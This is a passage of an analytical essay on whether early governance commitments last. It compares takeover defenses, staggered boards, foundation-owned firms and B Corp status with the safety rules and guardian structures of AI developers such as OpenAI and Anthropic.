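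Over three years, such a difference would make a firm that kept its model worth almost six times as much as one that didn't. That effect is too large to take literally, since it comes from 42 firms during the dot-com boom and crash.

It is also hard to tell whether changing the model caused the failures. Hannan said in a Stanford Graduate School of Business article (2007) that start-ups sometimes changed their model under pressure from investors, particularly when money was short, and that managers often did so to cut costs. A firm that is running out of money is more likely both to change how it treats its staff and to fail. The researchers reduced this problem by counting only failures after their interviews and by adjusting for revenue. But they couldn't find revenue figures for about a third of the monthly observations, so some firms may have been in worse trouble than the data showed.

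An earlier paper from the Stanford project, *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001), found that staff turnover was higher at firms that had changed their employment model, and that the extra departures were concentrated among the most senior employees. A developer that abandons a founding safety promise might lose its longest-serving researchers. But the Stanford studies concern how firms treat their employees, who may care much less about a rule on releasing AI models.

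A founding choice may also last mainly because the founder stays in charge. According to Baron and colleagues, 57% of the firms still led by a founder had kept every element of the original model, compared with 23% of those with a later chief executive. Some of the later chief executives were probably hired to make changes. Even so, the gap is a reason not to assume that a rule will outlast the people who wrote it. Dario Amodei still runs Anthropic and Sam Altman still runs OpenAI, so neither company's rules have yet been tested under a chief executive who had no part in founding it.

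### Takeover defenses written before a share sale

Before they first sell shares to the public, companies often adopt takeover defenses, which are rules that make it harder for an outsider to gain control against the directors' wishes. With a staggered board, for example, stockholders elect only about a third of the directors each year, so a hostile buyer may need two annual elections to win a majority. Takeover defenses are a useful comparison for early oversight commitments because many of them are in the certificate of incorporation and researchers can follow them for years.

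If investors priced every rule accurately, founders would bear the cost of bad rules and would have reason to adopt only those that made the company more valuable. Robert Daines and Michael Klausner tested this idea in 2001 with a sample of 310 companies that had gone public in the mid-1990s. Takeover defenses were common, but the pattern did not fit theories that they benefit stockholders, for example by helping a company bargain for a higher price. In *Takeover Defenses of IPO Firms* (2002), Field and Karpoff similarly found that managers tended to adopt defenses when they were well paid, owned few shares and faced weak oversight. The defenses made a later takeover less likely without raising the price when one happened.

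Other studies are more favorable. Johnson, Karpoff and Yi (2015), in *The bonding hypothesis of takeover defenses*, found that newly listed companies used more defenses when they had important business relationships to protect. A customer that designs its product around a small supplier's parts wants to know that a new owner won't change the supplier's plans. A mission guardian is meant to give outsiders similar reassurance about what future owners can do. *How Does Private Firm Innovation Affect Anti-Takeover Provisions in Corporate Charters?* (2018) reports that highly innovative companies with strong defenses had higher valuations when they went public than other companies did. Investors will evidently pay well for a company that limits its owners' power, though they may be paying for the innovation despite the limits.

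Companies rarely remove these takeover defenses. *The Lifecycle Effects of Corporate Takeover Defenses* (Johnson, Karpoff and Yi, 2021) followed 2,283 companies that went public in the United States between 1997 and 2011, checking for six kinds of defense each year until 2014. In any given year, only 1.3% of companies removed a defense, and 93.3% removed none during the study. Most surviving companies still had their original defenses after 10 or 15 years.

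The 93.3% figure somewhat overstates how safe the rules were. The researchers observed each company for about seven years on average, and at 1.3% a year, about 12% of companies would remove a defense within ten years. More importantly, other companies bought 1,038 of the 2,283, or 45%. A buyer can normally replace the certificate of the company it acquires, so a defense could disappear without the company removing it, which would count as a failure for a safety rule.

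Takeover defenses also outlasted their usefulness. Johnson and colleagues estimated that each additional defense was associated with $23.0 million more in company value at the time of the share sale, but $41.5 million less among companies that had been listed for ten years. The pattern also held among the 544 companies that survived at least that long, so changes in which companies remained in the sample do not fully explain it. Young companies depend more on a few large customers, whom defenses reassure. In older companies, defenses are more likely to protect managers who hoard cash or make poor acquisitions.

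Unlike takeover defenses, an AI developer's safety rules could become more valuable to the public as its models become more powerful. But they might also become outdated and stay just as hard to remove, as those defenses did. A guardian with power to approve changes would handle that better than a fixed rule that only a supermajority can amend.

Takeover defenses are harder to remove because they protect managers. Directors usually have to propose any change to the certificate, and many would rather keep a rule that protects their positions. Stockholders who want to remove the rule have to organize, though each would gain only a little from success. Johnson and colleagues found that companies were less likely to remove defenses when more of those defenses needed the consent of both board and stockholders.

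Managers have much less reason to defend a safety rule, which restrains them, than a takeover defense, which protects them. The survival of takeover defenses is therefore weak evidence that a safety framework will last, since the managers it restrains can rewrite it. It is better evidence that a guardian's powers will last when the guardian can veto changes to them, because that guardian is in the same position as a manager protected by a staggered board.

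### How investors removed staggered boards

Staggered boards at large American companies are the main exception. More than half of the companies in the S&P 500 stock index had one in the early 2000s, but only about one in ten did by the middle of the next decade. Directors normally had to propose removing a staggered board and stockholders had to approve it, so this was one of the better-protected defenses. Even so, companies in the study by Johnson and colleagues removed it more often than any other defense.

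Proposals to abolish staggered (or "classified") boards have made up more than a third of stockholders' governance proposals since 1997, according to *Do Classified Boards Deter Takeovers?* From 2012 to 2014, the Shareholder Rights Project, a Harvard Law School clinic, represented pension funds and other large investors who opposed staggered boards, and about 100 major companies agreed to give up theirs or did so after a vote.

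Most of the investors' proposals were advisory, so the directors could legally have ignored them. But large funds could vote against directors at the next election, and resisting a popular proposal looked bad. The clinic also made the campaign easier to run, because it could send much the same proposal to many companies. A fund that owned shares in all of them gained from every success. The rule had lasted for decades partly because no single stockholder found it worthwhile to organize against it.

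Staggered boards have been growing more popular among newly listed companies, where founders and early investors wrote the certificates of incorporation, while disappearing at large companies, where a few big funds could coordinate.

Investors could campaign against mission guardians in a similar way, but they would have less leverage at OpenAI and Anthropic, where outside investors can't choose the directors. Directors there can ignore a popular investor campaign without risking defeat at the next annual election. Directors would not have this protection at a developer that adopts a safety committee but lets ordinary stockholders elect directors.

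### Companies that foundations control

Many companies in Northern Europe are controlled by nonprofit foundations that investors can't remove. The founder typically gives the foundation a controlling stake. The foundation's board members usually choose their own successors, and their pay does not depend on the company's profits. Such foundations control about a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest corporations. In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, Hansmann and Thomsen (2018) studied 110 Danish examples to find out why these companies have performed so well.

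*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) used Danish data to compare foundation-owned companies with companies under other forms of ownership. It found that foundations were more stable owners, and that their companies borrowed less, kept their managers longer and survived at higher rates.

Part of that advantage may arise because founders seldom set up foundations to own businesses that are about to collapse. Suppose 25% of ordinary companies reach age 20 and 10% reach 40. A company that has already reached 20 then has a 40% chance of reaching 40. If founders gave only 20-year-old companies to foundations, those companies would be four times as likely as an average start-up to reach 40, even if the foundations did nothing for them.

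Fried and Reiter object that at Novo Nordisk and Hershey, the controlling body's mission closely matches investors' interests. The Novo Nordisk Foundation pays for scientific research, and the trust that controls Hershey supports a school for disadvantaged children. Both can do more good when the company makes more money. Bosch and Patagonia also have owners with a mission, but Fried and Reiter point out that these companies have no profit-seeking investors to object.

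The Danish evidence does seem to count against the idea that self-appointed boards are bound to run a company badly, but it is little help in predicting how a guardian that may have to stop a profitable launch would behave. Like the Danish foundations, OpenAI's Foundation makes grants that depend on the value of its shares. That could help the Foundation's control last, for the same reason that theirs does, but it could also make the Foundation reluctant to use that control for safety.

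Even a well-aligned trust may decide to give up control. In 2002, Hershey's trustees tried to sell the company to diversify the trust's investments. The town objected, Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to stop the sale, and the trustees abandoned it. The arrangement they had inherited was nearly a century old, but it survived because an outsider intervened. Similarly, the directors of OpenAI's Foundation can give up the shares that secure its control unless a state persuades a court to stop them.

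### Etsy and Veeva

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, adopted a public commitment early and lost it soon after selling shares. In 2012 it became a certified B Corp, a designation the nonprofit B Lab awards to companies that meet its social and environmental standards. The certification is separate from public benefit corporation (PBC) status, which a company acquires under state law, but B Lab required certified companies in states such as Delaware to adopt PBC status eventually.

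Etsy listed its shares in April 2015 without first becoming a public benefit corporation. In May 2017, under pressure from activist investors, the company replaced its chief executive and cut jobs. Later that year it decided not to convert and gave up its B Corp certification.

Etsy had probably waited too long. Before the listing, it could have sought the votes from a fairly small group of founders, employees and early investors. By 2017 it needed the approval of two thirds of all outstanding shares, and an unhappy group of public investors was unlikely to agree for the sake of a certificate.

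Veeva, which makes software for drug companies, did the reverse. It went public in 2013 as a conventional corporation and became a PBC in 2021, as Boston 25 News notes. By then Delaware had reduced the required vote to a simple majority, and nearly all the votes cast favored the change.

Investors will therefore accept a commitment late if they give up little by doing so. PBC status lets directors balance profit against other goals almost as they choose, and Veeva's stockholders could later remove it by the same majority that approved it. Their approval does not suggest that they would have accepted a guardian with the power to stop sales. Founders who want such a guardian still have good reason to create it before they need public investors' votes.

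### When AI developers adopted their structures

AI developers have made these choices at very different stages.

| Company | When it adopted a structure | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Nonprofit form at its founding in 2015 | Leaders tried to end nonprofit control in 2024 and had to keep part of it |
| Anthropic | Early plan in 2021; trust created in 2023 | The trust gained more board seats; the founders gained special votes in 2026 |
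| DeepMind | Sought independence after Google bought it in 2014 | Google refused |
| xAI | Benefit corporation at its founding in 2023 | Gave up the status by May 2024 |
| The companies Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI | No guardian | No guardian to remove |

OpenAI's founding as a nonprofit constrained its later plans, from the capped-profit subsidiary it created in 2019 to the restructuring it had to negotiate with two attorneys general.

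OpenAI and xAI both made their commitments at founding, but xAI's proved less durable. It dropped its benefit status within about a year, which it could do without the agreement of anyone outside the company. OpenAI, however, had put its assets into a charity that state officials supervise. The outcomes seem to have differed mainly because of who had to consent to a change.

Anthropic created its trust before it raised most of its money. It raised $124 million in its Series A in 2021. In November 2026, investors paid about $94 billion for shares in its public offering, more than 700 times as much. Had Anthropic first proposed the trust in 2026, investors would have known much more about how expensive a delayed release could be. They might still have accepted the trust, given how much they wanted the shares, but the company would have had to persuade them. Instead, the trust was already in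 place, and earlier investors had agreed to it.

Sutskever and Murati had both seen a guardian in action during the fight over Altman's dismissal. Gioino reports that neither adopted a guardian structure when they later founded their own companies. They may have concluded that guardians work badly, or they may have wanted control for themselves. Fried told Gioino that even a guardian that works as intended can slow a company down, because managers and investors must also win over the trustees or their directors.

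OpenAI's founders could set it up as a nonprofit in 2015 without knowing how expensive the constraints would become. Founders and investors now know that history. Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will deliberately choose a guardian that investors can't remove. The better such arrangements hold up, the more reluctant new founders may be to adopt them without a government requirement.

### Strong rules and rules that nobody tested

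A rule can last because attempts to remove it failed or because nobody wanted to remove it, so its survival alone is weak evidence that it is strong. Suppose a strong rule survives 80% of serious attempts to remove it, a weak one survives 20%, and each has a 5% chance of facing such an attempt every year. The strong rule then has about a 90% chance of lasting ten years and the weak one about 66%, so lasting that long is only 1.4 times as likely with a strong rule. Surviving one serious attempt is much better evidence of strength, because it is four times as likely with a strong rule.

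By this test, the persistence of employment models at Silicon Valley start-ups isn't evidence of legal strength, since no rule prevented change. Takeover defenses provide somewhat better evidence. Many older companies kept defenses that seemed to reduce their value, which suggests that stockholders would have gained from removing them but couldn't easily do so. But managers often wanted to keep the defenses, which may be why they lasted.

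Nobody is known to have seriously tried to abolish Anthropic's trust, so its first three years show little about how well it would resist an attempt. During the same period, Anthropic's management wanted to drop the promise to pause, and did so without needing the trustees' consent. The trust may have survived because it is harder to remove than the promise was, or only because the founders have had no reason to remove it.

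OpenAI offers a better comparison because its leaders wanted to loosen two commitments at about the same time. In April 2025 they weakened the company's safety framework on their own authority. They were also trying to end the nonprofit's control, but the two attorneys general made them keep much of it. The company, its leaders and the competitive pressure were the same in both cases, but only the second change needed to satisfy someone outside OpenAI.

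The comparison is imperfect because nonprofit control also attracted far more public attention and dated from 2015, while the framework was less than two years old. But age alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons was almost seven years old when the company deleted it, which it could do without anyone else's permission.
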